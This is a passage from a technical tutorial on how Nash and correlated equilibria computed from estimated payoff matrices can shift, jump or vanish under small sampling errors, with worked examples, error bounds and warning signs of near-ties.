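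When the players are interchangeable, analysts often consider only symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same mixture. Uniqueness can then fail with two players as well. Viossat gives a game with three strategies and a single symmetric equilibrium, which uses only the first strategy. Lowering one payoff for each player by 0.01 produces three symmetric equilibria, each with at least 99% of the probability on the first strategy. If the original equilibrium had been quasi-strict, small errors that preserved the symmetry would have left exactly one symmetric equilibrium.

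### How far a zero-sum equilibrium can move

None of these results limits the size of the drift. For zero-sum games, *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2024) studies a number that determines how strongly the solution can respond to payoff errors, although the paper is mainly about how fast certain algorithms find an equilibrium.

They start from the duality gap. For a pair of mixtures x and y, this is

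Φ(x, y) = (the most any row earns against y) − (the least x earns against any column).

It equals the sum of the two players' regrets, so it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. The game's error-bound modulus, κ, relates this gap to distance. It is the largest number for which

Φ(x, y) ≥ κ × (distance from (x, y) to the nearest equilibrium)

holds for every pair of mixtures. Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean kind: square the change in each probability for both players, add the squares and take the square root. If κ is large, moving away from equilibrium quickly creates regret. If κ is small, the players can be far from equilibrium with hardly any regret.

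To see what this implies for an estimated matrix, let x̂ and ŷ be the computed mixtures and v̂ the computed value. In Â, x̂ earns at least v̂ against every column, and no row earns more than v̂ against ŷ. In A, each of these payoffs may differ by τ, so

Φ(x̂, ŷ) ≤ (v̂ + τ) − (v̂ − τ) = 2τ.

In a zero-sum game, then, the two regrets together are at most 2τ, which is stronger than the general theorem's limit of 2τ for each. Dividing by κ gives

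distance to equilibrium ≤ 2τ/κ.

The κ in this formula is the modulus of the true matrix, which the analyst doesn't have. But exchanging A and Â in the argument shows that every true equilibrium lies within 2τ/κ̂ of an equilibrium of Â, where κ̂ is the modulus of the estimated matrix.

Anagnostides and Sandholm use a diagonal matrix to show that κ can be arbitrarily small even in a game with three strategies per player. In one version, the row player earns 0.01 if both players choose their first strategy, 0.02 if both choose their second, and 1 if both choose their third. All other payoffs are zero. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities are inversely proportional to the diagonal payoffs, so both players choose their first, second and third strategies with probabilities 0.662, 0.331 and 0.007.

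Suppose sampling raises the first payoff by 0.01, which is 1% of the payoff range. The first two strategies then look equally good, and the weights become (0.495, 0.495, 0.010). Each player moves a sixth of their probability from the first strategy to the second. Yet if both play the computed mixtures in the true game, neither player's regret exceeds 0.003. An error of the same size in the other direction would reduce the first payoff to zero, and the column player would then always choose the first column.

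The modulus κ of this game is only 0.0053. If the row player always plays the third strategy while the column player keeps the equilibrium mixture, their pair of mixtures is 1.24 away from equilibrium, but the duality gap is only 0.0066, which equals the value of the game. For τ = 0.01, the bound 2τ/κ is 3.7, which doesn't rule out any pair of mixtures because no two pairs can be more than 2 apart.

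Calculating κ for matching pennies and the small game as well shows how much it varies:

| Game | Payoff range | κ | Limit on distance when τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 2 | 1.41 | 0.0014 |
| Small game with four rows | 4 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Diagonal game | 1 | 0.0053 | 0.37 |

### Why some equilibria are more sensitive

Three quantities explain these differences. Anagnostides and Sandholm define them for games with a unique equilibrium and no ties between used and unused strategies:

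- The smallest probability, α, is the lowest weight that a player gives to any strategy in the support. If it is tiny, a small drift can remove that strategy.
- The smallest payoff gap, β, is the least by which any unused strategy falls short of the used ones. If it is tiny, a small error can bring that strategy in.
- The conditioning, γ, concerns the linear equations that determine the probabilities within the support. If two strategies earn nearly the same against every opposing strategy, their equations nearly repeat each other, and a slight change in the payoffs can move the solution a long way.

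To calculate γ, Anagnostides and Sandholm first remove one strategy from each player's support, since its probability follows from the others. The remaining equations have a square matrix of coefficients. They measure the distance from each column of that matrix to the nearest combination of the other columns, and γ is the smallest of these distances.

In the small game, β is the weak point. Row 3 earns only 1/3 less than the rows in use, so moving weight onto it lowers the payoff only slightly, and this keeps κ at 0.25. The diagonal game has no unused strategies, and its weak points are the other two quantities, α at 0.0066 and γ at 0.030.

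Each player has their own α, β and γ. Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that κ is at least roughly

α²βγ / (Mk³),

where M is the largest payoff in absolute value and k is the smaller of the two players' numbers of strategies. The full statement combines the two players' quantities in two ways and takes the smaller result. It also omits a constant factor, so it doesn't give a numerical guarantee. For the diagonal game, where β counts as 1 because every strategy is in use, the expression comes to about 0.00000005, some 100,000 times smaller than the actual κ. The three quantities are more useful for finding out what makes a solution fragile than for calculating how far it can move.

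The same paper defines a game as δ-support-stable if every matrix within δ of it has a unique equilibrium with the same support and no ties between used and unused strategies. In such a game, κ is at least some polynomial in δ and the reciprocals of the numbers of strategies. So if sizeable errors leave the support unchanged, there is also a limit on how far the probabilities within it can move. A simple example is a 2×2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Adjacent entries in each row and column differ by 1, so the support stays the same for any τ below 0.5.

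The number δ measures the whole error matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It is therefore not directly comparable with τ, which limits the error in each entry. If each entry is off by at most τ, the spectral norm of an n × m error matrix is at most τ√(nm), or 14τ for a 14×14 table.

### Computing limits for each probability

An analyst with a zero-sum matrix can bound each row's equilibrium probability without calculating κ. By the same reasoning that bounded the values in the previous section, any equilibrium strategy of the true game guarantees the row player at least v̂ − 2τ in Â. For each row, the analyst can solve two linear programs to find the lowest and highest probabilities compatible with this guarantee, and the true probability must lie between them.

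For the diagonal game with τ = 0.001, the results are these:

| Strategy | Computed probability | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.662 | 0.462 | 0.764 |
| Second | 0.331 | 0.231 | 0.533 |
| Third | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.307 |

The analyst can't tell which of the first two strategies has more weight. With τ = 0.01, every range runs from 0 to 1. In matching pennies with τ = 0.001, by contrast, the probability of heads must lie between 0.499 and 0.501.

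The same approach can check the support. If the lowest possible probability of a used strategy is above zero, every true equilibrium uses that strategy. For an unused row, the analyst considers all column mixtures that hold the row player to at most v̂ + 2τ in Â, and finds the row's highest payoff against any of them. If this is below v̂ − 2τ, no true equilibrium uses the row. In the small game, these checks confirm the support for any τ below 0.1. The exact threshold is 1/6, so the checks are somewhat conservative.

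Balcan and Braverman use the same kind of constraint in an algorithm that measures the stability of a whole constant-sum game (one in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total). For a chosen amount of regret, the algorithm approximates how far from equilibrium the players could be. Its running time is polynomial in the number of strategies, but the exponent grows rapidly as the chosen regret shrinks. A separate range for each strategy's probability is easier to compute and shows which strategies are uncertain.

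### Games that are not zero-sum

Balcan and Braverman define stability for two-player games in general. A game is (τ, Δ)-perturbation-stable if, whenever each payoff changes by at most τ, every equilibrium of the changed game lies within Δ of some equilibrium of the original. To measure the distance between two equilibria, they find the share of probability that would have to move to turn one mixture into the other for each player, and take the larger share. Every game is stable with Δ = 1, so the definition is informative only when Δ is small. The public goods game has Δ = 0 for errors below its threshold, since its equilibrium does not move.

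They prove that this definition is equivalent to a condition on a single matrix. A game is (τ, Δ)-perturbation-stable exactly when each of its well-supported 2τ-equilibria lies within Δ of an equilibrium. A pair of mixtures is a well-supported ε-equilibrium if every strategy that a player uses, however rarely, earns within ε of the best reply.

One half of the proof applies the argument behind the 2τ regret bound to each strategy in use. The other half starts with any well-supported 2τ-equilibrium. Adjusting the payoffs in each row by at most τ can make all the used rows tie for best, and the same works for the columns, so the pair of strategies is an exact equilibrium of some game within τ.

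The well-supported condition narrows down where the true equilibrium can be. The previous section placed it among the 2τ-equilibria of Â, but many of those give some probability to strategies that are clearly bad. Suppose τ is 0.005 and one strategy earns 0.05 less than another against everything. A player who uses the worse strategy a fifth of the time has a regret of 0.01, which equals 2τ, so the regret condition allows it. The well-supported condition excludes the worse strategy because 0.05 is more than 2τ. If errors in the two players' payoffs are unrelated, every well-supported 2τ-equilibrium is the exact equilibrium of some game within τ of Â, so none can be ruled out. In a zero-sum game, one error changes both players' payoffs at once, so some of these candidates may be impossible.

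A game can be stable in this sense and still have more than one equilibrium. In one of Balcan and Braverman's examples, two people each decide whether to stay at home or go to one of several meeting places. Staying at home has a payoff of 1/2. Going out has a payoff of 1 if the other person chooses the same place and 0 otherwise. There are many equilibria, including one for each meeting place. If τ is below 1/12, every equilibrium of the changed game is within 4τ of an equilibrium of the original. But a solver could return the equilibrium at one meeting place for Â and at a different one for A, and the game would still count as stable.

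Balcan and Braverman's strong version of the definition excludes this by requiring that all equilibria of all the changed games lie close to one fixed equilibrium. If the game has a mixed equilibrium, this version can hold only when Δ is at least τ/8, so some drift is unavoidable. Lotidis and colleagues similarly use geometry to show that some small change always moves an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, where every player uses every strategy.

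### Almost all games are stable to some degree

Two older definitions describe equilibria that may move but don't disappear. *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games* calls an equilibrium strongly stable if, after any small change in the payoffs, the new game has exactly one equilibrium near the original. This nearby equilibrium must also vary continuously with the payoffs, so it approaches the original as the error shrinks. The paper restates the definition as a requirement that a matrix of derivatives be invertible in a suitable sense. Viossat notes that the equilibria of a two-player game are all strongly stable exactly when they are all quasi-strict. With three players, an equilibrium can be strongly stable without being quasi-strict. The paper gives a game with two equilibria that are not quasi-strict, only one of which is strongly stable.

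Essential equilibria satisfy a weaker condition. An equilibrium is essential if every game close enough to the original has at least one equilibrium near it (Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl, 2018, *Essential equilibrium in normal-form games with perturbed actions and payoffs*). The nearby game may have several such equilibria, and their supports may differ from the original's. An equilibrium is not essential if an arbitrarily small error can leave the game with no equilibrium near it.

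Such equilibria are rare. Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl credit Wu Wen-Tsün and Jiang Jia-He with showing in 1962 that all equilibria are essential in generic finite games. As τ shrinks to zero, the equilibria of Â must approach equilibria of A, because their regret in A also shrinks to zero. An equilibrium of A may have no nearby counterpart in Â, but a theorem M. K. Fort published in 1951 implies that this can happen only in exceptional games. Viossat notes a stronger result: in almost all finite games, every equilibrium is strongly stable, and small enough errors leave the number of equilibria unchanged.

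"Almost all" here means that a game with randomly drawn payoffs has zero probability of being an exception, but a typical game may still be close to one. Suppose the differences that determine a support are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 in win rate, and τ is 0.05. The probability of an exact tie is zero, but a fifth of the differences are smaller than 2τ, and sampling error could reverse any of them. The theorems guarantee that some positive error is harmless, but in a given game that error may be far smaller than the τ the analyst can achieve.

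Sampling error also hides the exceptional cases. Anagnostides and Sandholm point out that adding any amount of independent Gaussian noise to every payoff of a zero-sum game gives it a unique equilibrium with probability 1. They also prove that the noisy game's κ is probably above some polynomial in the noise level. That lower bound is of little use here because it weakens as the estimates become more accurate.

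The earlier pool contained two exact copies of a program, which tie in the true game. If the sampling errors are Gaussian, the estimated game will almost certainly have just one equilibrium, and it will be quasi-strict, strongly stable and essential. An analyst who checks only these properties will miss the tie. The analyst can find it only by comparing the difference between the copies' estimated payoffs with the sampling error, which is at least as large.

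## Recognising near-ties that reverse the solution

Two strategies are nearly tied when their payoffs differ by no more than the error in those payoffs. A near-tie between two copies of the same program is harmless, because it makes no difference which copy a player uses. But when the strategies play quite differently, a very small error can replace the whole solution.

### A solution that jumps

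In this zero-sum game, one payoff, h, is close to zero. The row player wants high payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | h | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

If h is positive, the row player mixes so that both columns give the same expected payoff. When Row 1 has probability p, the expected payoff is ph against Left and 1 − p against Right, so p = 1/(1 + h). If h is negative, Row 2 gives a higher payoff than Row 1 against both columns, so the row player always chooses it. If h is zero, every mixture of the two rows is optimal, because each guarantees the row player at least 0 and the column player can hold the payoff to 0 by choosing Left.

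| h | Probability of Row 1 | Probability of Left | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.0001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The value and the column player's mixture hardly change from one line to the next. The row player's mixture changes almost completely when h crosses zero, and the jump grows slightly as the two values of h get closer together.

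Either wrong answer lowers the row player's guaranteed payoff by only 0.0099. If h is really 0.01, a player who uses Row 2 guarantees 0 instead of 0.0099. If h is really −0.01, a player who uses the 0.990 mixture guarantees −0.0099 instead of 0. Regret can be somewhat larger. In the second case it is 0.0196 if the column player also uses the computed mixture, because the column player then occasionally plays Right, against which Row 2 does better. This is still below the 2τ limit, which is 0.04 here.

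### Why no exact solver can be continuous

Suppose a solver returns an exact equilibrium for every matrix. The probability it gives Row 1 must approach 1 as h falls towards zero, but stay at 0 as h rises towards zero. Its answer therefore jumps at h = 0, whatever it returns there. More decimal places or a better algorithm would not remove the jump, because the answers on both sides are correct.

A tie-breaking rule doesn't help either. When h is even slightly positive, the only equilibrium puts nearly all the weight on Row 1, although Row 2 weakly dominates Row 1 at h = 0 and so seems the better choice there.

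Pauly (2009), in *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?*, used the same kind of matrix, with two payoffs on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, to prove that finding Nash equilibria is discontinuous in general. If the diagonal payoffs are a and b − a, both players choose their second strategy with probability a/b. Solving such a game therefore means dividing a by b, and when both are close to zero, tiny errors can move the quotient anywhere between 0 and 1. Pauly also proved that finding pure equilibria is less discontinuous, because the solver only has to choose from a finite list. Finding correlated equilibria is exactly as discontinuous as finding Nash equilibria.

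*On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) gives a later example, with diagonal payoffs of 2δ and δ. At equilibrium, each player chooses the first strategy with probability 1/3. Swapping the two payoffs changes this probability to 2/3, however small δ is.

The error in this example is δ and the largest payoff is 2δ, so the error is half the payoff range. An analyst would notice that, but it is easier to miss in a larger table. Suppose each player also has a third strategy that loses 1 against either of the opponent's first two and draws against the third. Neither player uses it, so the solution is the same, but the payoff range is now 2. If δ is 0.001, the error is only 1/2000 of the range, yet it still moves a third of each player's probability between the first two strategies.

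The same paper shows that an approximate equilibrium can stay fixed while the exact equilibrium moves. If the game alternates between the two matrices for T rounds, the exact equilibrium moves a total distance of at least T/2. But if both players choose each strategy with probability 1/2 in every round, neither player's regret ever exceeds δ/4.

The impossibility applies only to solvers that return exact equilibria, which suggests returning approximate ones instead. In the first game, a solver could raise the probability of Row 1 steadily from 0 at h = −0.01 to 0.990 at h = 0.01. Its answer would then be continuous, and the row player's guaranteed payoff would stay within 0.0013 of the best possible throughout that interval. Regularised equilibria apply the same idea more systematically.

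### Reversed dominance

In a zero-sum game, a reversal cannot cost a player more than 2τ in guaranteed payoff. Other games have no such protection. In this one, each cell lists the row player's payoff first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1.99, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

T beats B by 0.01 against both columns. The column player's best reply to T is L, so the only equilibrium is (T, L), where the players receive 2 and 5.

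Now suppose that every estimate of the row player's payoffs is off by 0.01, in directions that swap the two rows. B then appears to dominate T. The column player's best reply to B is R, so the solver returns (B, R), where the true payoffs are 0.99 for the row player and 1 for the column player. The row player loses about half their payoff and the column player loses four-fifths. Yet the regret at (B, R) is 0.01 for the row player and zero for the column player, so the solution looks excellent by that measure.

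As in Shoham and Leyton-Brown's game, most of the change in payoff comes from the other player's response. Using B instead of T lowers the row player's payoff by only 0.01, and the column player's switch to R lowers it by another 1.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *A Computational Characterization of Multiagent Games with Fallacious Rewards*, give a game in which this happens to both players at once:

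| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | −10, −10 | 9, −9 |
| D | −9, 9 | 10, 10 |

D and R are dominant by a margin of 1, and (D, R) gives each player 10. Errors of up to 2 reverse both dominances, so the only equilibrium of the estimated game is (U, L), where each player receives −10. Errors just above 0.5 would be enough if they raised the payoffs from each player's worse strategy and lowered those from the better one. At (U, L), switching would raise a player's own payoff by 1 and the other player's by 19. Each player's regret is therefore only 1, although both payoffs are 20 lower than at (D, R).

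It would be useful to know whether the true and estimated games have any equilibria with similar payoffs. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that answering this for two given games is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A fast method that works for all games is therefore unlikely, even for someone who knows both matrices.

Iterated elimination, the repeated deletion of dominated strategies, can spread the effect of one reversal to any number of players. In a game with ten players in a line, each chooses A or B. The first player earns 0.01 more from A. Each of the others earns 1 for matching the player before them and 0 otherwise. Deleting B for the first player makes A dominant for the second, then for the third, and so on until everyone plays A. If sampling error reverses the first player's comparison, the computed solution has everyone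 playing B instead.

The smallest margin in the chain is the one to check. Nine of the ten deletions in this game have a margin of 1, and an analyst who looked only at a typical margin, or at the last one, would wrongly conclude that the solution was safe. In the auction game from the first section, the second deletion depends on the comparison between 36.9 and 36.8, so reversing that comparison would stop the elimination.

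### Equilibria that vanish

A near-tie can also remove an equilibrium without moving the others. In the next game, both players receive 1 at (T, L) and 0 everywhere else.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria, (T, L) and (B, R). The second is an equilibrium only because of ties, since a player who switches alone from (B, R) gets the same payoff. If the row player's payoff at (T, R) rises above 0, even by a millionth, T strictly dominates B and (B, R) is no longer an equilibrium. Procaccia and Rosenschein use a version with payoffs of 2 at the top left, where (U, L) remains an equilibrium under any errors of up to 1, but arbitrarily small errors can eliminate (D, R).

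The set of equilibria is upper hemicontinuous, which means that if a sequence of games approaches A and a sequence of their equilibria approaches some strategy profile, that profile is an equilibrium of A. This follows from the 2τ theorem. The set need not be lower hemicontinuous, which would require every equilibrium of A to be essential, meaning that all sufficiently close games have an equilibrium near it. (B, R) is not essential. The first game also fails this condition at h = 0, where playing each row half the time is optimal but far from the solution for any other h.

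*Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games* (2020) points out that solutions defined as fixed points, including Nash equilibria, often have the upper property without the lower one. The upper property means that enough data will eliminate false equilibria. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's game, for example, the false equilibrium at (U, L) cannot occur once τ is below 0.005. Without the lower property, a true equilibrium may be missing from the estimated game however much data there is.

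(B, R) remains an equilibrium only if the estimates put the row player's payoff at (B, R) above the one at (T, R), and the column player's payoff at (B, R) above the one at (B, L). If the errors are independent and symmetric, each condition holds half the time, so the solver can find (B, R) in a quarter of estimated matrices, whether each entry is the average of a hundred runs or a million.

Lotidis and colleagues describe stricter definitions of equilibrium, starting with Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection in the 1970s, that aim to exclude equilibria that the slightest change in payoffs can eliminate. Such a definition rules out (B, R) in the exact game, because both players use weakly dominated strategies. But sampling error hides the ties in payoffs, as it hid the one between two copies of a program. In the quarter of samples where (B, R) remains an equilibrium, it looks strict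 and meets all these definitions.

Approximate equilibria don't vanish so abruptly. After the payoff at (T, R) rises by 0.01, (B, R) still has a regret of only 0.01.

For zero-sum games, *Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers* (2025) proves that the set of ε-equilibria is both upper and lower hemicontinuous, where ε is positive and bounds the sum of the two players' regrets. Lower hemicontinuity holds because moving any ε-equilibrium slightly towards an exact equilibrium brings the total regret below ε, which leaves room for a small change in the payoffs.

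### How likely a reversal is

In the first game, the solver's choice of row depends on whether the estimate for Row 1 against Left is above or below the estimate for Row 2 against Left. The true gap is h. If each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The chance of a reversal is therefore

Φ(−h / (√2 σ)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. For h = 0.01 and σ = 0.01, this is about 24%. Halving σ to 0.005 lowers it to about 8%.

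The same formula applies to any two estimated payoffs. Suppose one program wins 51% of its games against an opponent and another wins 50%, with no draws. The last column shows how many games each program would have to play against that opponent.

| Gap divided by σ | Chance of reversal | Games per program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 100 |
| 1 | 24% | 2,500 |
| 2 | 8% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 22,500 |
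| 4 | 0.2% | 40,000 |

These chances are for a single comparison. If fifty gaps in a table are each twice the standard error, about four of them will probably be reversed.

Running both programs under the same random conditions can make a reversal less likely, because part of the error then affects both estimates equally and cancels out in their difference. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of the difference is half what it would be with independent errors. A gap equal to σ then has an 8% chance of reversal instead of 24%. Quadrupling the number of independent runs would give the same improvement.

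In the first game, with h and σ both at 0.01, the solver returns pure Row 2 in 24% of samples. It returns pure Row 1 in another 13%, because the errors can also make Left dominant for the column player. In the remaining 63%, it returns a mixture with nearly all the weight on Row 1. The probability of Row 1 averages about 0.75 across samples, but hardly any sample gives a probability near 0.75.

Reversing a dominance completely takes more than one error. In the game with T and B, the estimates have to put B ahead of T in both columns. With the same noise in every entry, the possibilities are these:

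| Order in the estimates | Chance | Equilibria of the estimated game |
|---|---|---|
| T ahead in both columns | 58% | (T, L) |
| T ahead only against L | 18% | (T, L), (B, R) and a mixed equilibrium |
| T ahead only against R | 18% | one mixed equilibrium |
| B ahead in both columns | 6% | (B, R) |

A full reversal is fairly rare, but there is a 36% chance that the dominance disappears because the estimates favour T in one column and B in the other. On the third line, the row player plays T with probability about 1/6, and the column player's probability of L is the ratio of one small estimated gap to the sum of both. This is the unstable division in Pauly's proof, and the resulting probability can be anything between 0 and 1. If both players follow this equilibrium in the true game, the column player's expected payoff is about 0.83, less than at either (T, L) or (B, R).

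These probabilities change smoothly with the true payoffs, even though the equilibrium jumps. In the first game, if σ is 0.01 and h rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the chance that the estimates favour Row 1 rises from 24% to 76%. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, Kline and Tamer (2024) prove a similar general result for economic models in which firms' payoffs are partly random, such as one in which airlines decide whether to serve a route. They show that the distribution of equilibrium sets varies continuously as long as the payoffs have zero probability of landing exactly where the set of equilibria jumps.

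### Exact ties and more data

If the true gap is zero, each row has a 50% chance of coming out ahead, however many runs there are. A fresh sample of the same size reverses the order half the time. Adding runs to the existing data reverses it less often, because the new averages include the old runs. For example, if the analyst adds enough runs to quadruple the total, the order reverses with probability 1/3, so two times out of three the larger sample will appear to confirm the first answer even though the rows are exactly tied.

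More computing power doesn't remove this difficulty. Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, study algorithms that receive payoffs only as a series of increasingly accurate approximations, like those from repeated measurement. Even with one player and two options, no such algorithm can always name a best option. It has to choose after finitely many approximations, and if these haven't separated the two payoffs, the other option may turn out to be better. An ordinary solver can always solve Â because the entries of Â are exact numbers, but its solution doesn't establish which of two nearly tied options is better in A.

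Crook and Pauly show that the obstacle disappears if the analyst knows beforehand that the true game has only one equilibrium. The first game meets this condition for every h except zero. But no single level of accuracy is enough for all these values, since an h of 0.0001 requires estimates a hundred times as accurate as an h of 0.01. Keeping the chance of reversal the same then takes 10,000 times as many runs.

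An algorithm that can revise its answer can also succeed. Crook and Pauly prove that finitely many revisions are enough, with a maximum that depends on the size of the game. For two options, the algorithm can keep its first choice until the approximations prove the other one better, and then switch. However, it can't always determine whether a revision was the last. An analyst who keeps sampling is in much the same position, except that sampling gives limits on the error that are only probably correct.

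### Signs of a near-tie in a solver's output

The message that a solver has converged means only that it has solved Â accurately. Low regret and a stable value don't rule out a near-tie either, since both are normal when one exists. The following signs are more informative:

- An unused strategy earns almost as much as the used ones against the opponent's mixture. Many linear-programming solvers report this shortfall as the "reduced cost". If it is smaller than about two standard errors of the difference, the strategy may belong in the solution.
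- Two strategies have nearly the same payoff in every column that the opponent uses. The analyst should compare them directly, even if one has most of the probability and the other has none.
- A strategy has a very small positive probability. In the first game with h = 0.01, Row 2 has a probability of 0.010, which equals h/(1 + h). An error the size of h could double that figure or bring it to zero, and a slightly larger one could raise it to 1.
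- Removing a heavily used strategy barely changes the value. Row 1 has 99% of the probability in that game, but without it the value falls only from 0.0099 to 0. In a zero-sum game, a fall of more than 2τ proves that every true equilibrium uses the strategy. A smaller fall leaves the question open.
- One step in an iterated elimination has a much smaller margin than the others.
- A pure outcome with very different payoffs has low regret. When errors in the two players' payoffs are unrelated, an error of half an outcome's regret in Â can make it an equilibrium. For games with a pure equilibrium, *Precision game engineering through reshaping strategic payoffs* describes an optimisation that finds the smallest payoff changes needed to shift the game to another outcome. It is meant for people who want to redesign a game, but an analyst can also use it to look for fragile solutions.
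- The number of equilibria changes when the analyst adds data, as it does when an equilibrium depends on exact ties.
- The support changes when the analyst reorders the rows, uses another solver or moves one of the closest payoffs by a standard error. If it stays the same, that is weaker evidence, because errors in several payoffs at once can reverse a comparison that survives each error separately.

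## Handling correlated equilibria

The conditions that define a correlated equilibrium are linear, so a solver can find one by linear programming for any number of players. A tiny payoff error can still change the computed distribution a lot, either because the set of equilibria changes abruptly or because the solver returns a different equilibrium from a set that has hardly changed.

### The constraints and the shape they form

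In this coordination game, both players prefer to match, and e is a small number that may be positive or negative:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1 + e, 1 + e |

Let p(AB) be the probability that the mediator recommends A to the row player and B to the column player, and likewise for the other three outcomes. When the row player hears A, obeying contributes p(AA) to their expected payoff and switching to B would contribute (1 + e)p(AB). Treating the other recommendations the same way gives four constraints:

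- Row player told A: p(AA) ≥ (1 + e)p(AB)
- Row player told B: (1 + e)p(BB) ≥ p(BA)
- Column player told A: p(AA) ≥ (1 + e)p(BA)
- Column player told B: (1 + e)p(BB) ≥ p(AB)

In general, let z(k, o) be the probability that the mediator recommends k to a player and the combination o to everyone else. For every player and every pair of strategies k and l, the constraint is

Σₒ z(k, o) [u(l, o) − u(k, o)] ≤ 0.

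The left side is the gain from playing l whenever the mediator recommends k, weighted by the probability of that recommendation. A two-player game with 14 strategies per player has 364 such constraints on 196 probabilities.

Because the constraints are linear, the solutions form a polytope, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a polygon. For the coordination game at e = 0, it has five corners. Two are the pure outcomes (A, A) and (B, B), and one is the mixed Nash equilibrium, with probability 1/4 on each outcome. The other two each put probability 1/3 on (A, A), (B, B) and one of the mismatches. Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022), in *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, find the same five-cornered shape for a game in which two drivers meet at a crossing.

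The payoff differences determine the angles of the polytope's faces, so a payoff error can tilt the faces. Raising e from 0 to 0.02 leaves the two pure corners where they are and changes the probabilities at the other three by less than 0.007. Brandenburg and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive factor, doesn't change the polytope. Since only differences matter, adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs against one combination of opposing strategies doesn't change it either.

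### A total gain of at most 2τ

Suppose z is an exact correlated equilibrium of Â. Each payoff difference in the constraints is within 2τ of its true value. If a player receives recommendation k with probability π(k), they can therefore gain at most 2τπ(k) in the true game by replacing k with another strategy. The probabilities π(k) add up to 1, so even a player who plans a different switch for each recommendation can gain at most 2τ in total.

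The same argument with the matrices exchanged shows that every correlated equilibrium of A satisfies the constraints of Â once the analyst replaces each zero on the right with 2τπ(k). These loosened constraints are still linear, so the analyst can compute a range for each probability by linear programming, as for zero-sum games. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where Defect beats Cooperate by at least 1, the probability of cooperation must be zero for any τ below 0.5. In the coordination game, the probability of (A, A) can be anything from 0 to 1, because both pure outcomes are equilibria whatever the sign of e.

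### When the polytope collapses

In the zero-sum game [[h, 0], [0, 1]], the set of true correlated equilibria is a line segment when h = 0 and a single point for every other h, so no selection rule can prevent the jump described in the previous section.

Outside zero-sum games, a collapse can also change the payoffs drastically. This is a small version of a game from Lehrer, Solan and Viossat (2018), in *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games*:

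| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 100, 100 | 0, 100 |
| B | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

The correlated equilibria are all the mixtures of (T, L) and (B, R), so the highest total payoff in equilibrium is 200. But B weakly dominates T, and R weakly dominates L. If the row player's estimated payoff at (B, L) is even slightly higher than at (T, L), B becomes strictly dominant, and the only equilibrium left is (B, R), with a total payoff of 2. The same happens if the column player's estimated payoff at (T, R) is higher than at (T, L). With independent, symmetric errors, at least one of these errors occurs in three quarters of samples, however many runs the analyst has done.

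Cousins and colleagues warn that two games' best or worst equilibrium welfare may not be close even when every payoff in one game is close to its counterpart in the other. A small τ therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the best payoff that a mediator could achieve. Margins provide that guarantee. If the two payoffs of 100 that players can get by deviating from (T, L) were lower by α, then (T, L) would be a strict equilibrium and would survive any error below α/2. Lehrer and colleagues use the same change to make their examples robust.

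### When the objective switches corners

If there are many correlated equilibria, the analyst has to tell the solver which one to return. A common choice is to maximize the total payoff, which is a linear objective. In the coordination game, the total is 2 at (A, A) and 2 + 2e at (B, B). The solver puts all the probability on (A, A) when e is negative and on (B, B) when e is positive. When e is zero, every mixture of the two is optimal.

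Here the polytope barely moves, and the best total payoff changes only in proportion to e. The solution jumps because the total payoff is almost equal at two distant corners. Neither player has any regret at either corner. If the true e is 0.01 and the four payoffs at the two outcomes have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the solver picks the worse corner in 16% of samples.

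Total payoff is an especially poor selection rule in constant-sum games. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* points out that every outcome in these games has the same total. If the analyst estimates the two players' payoffs separately, sampling error makes the totals differ slightly, and the solver then chooses between equilibria based on noise.

### Viossat's theorem

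Neither kind of jump can happen near a game with only one correlated equilibrium. Viossat proves that if a finite game has a unique correlated equilibrium, every game close enough to it also has a unique one, with the same support. This holds for any number of players.

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which is also a correlated equilibrium, so a unique correlated equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium. Viossat's proof then uses linear programming duality to show that this equilibrium is quasi-strict, meaning that no unused strategy ties with the used ones. As explained earlier for Nash equilibria, small errors then leave an equilibrium with the same support, which is also quasi-strict. The new equilibrium satisfies the same constraints with equality as the old one.

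When the errors are small, the nearby game's entire polytope of correlated equilibria stays close to the original equilibrium, so the constraints that held there with strict inequality still do throughout the polytope. If the nearby game had another correlated equilibrium, its polytope would have a second corner, where at least one of those constraints would have to hold with equality. The nearby game therefore has only one correlated equilibrium.

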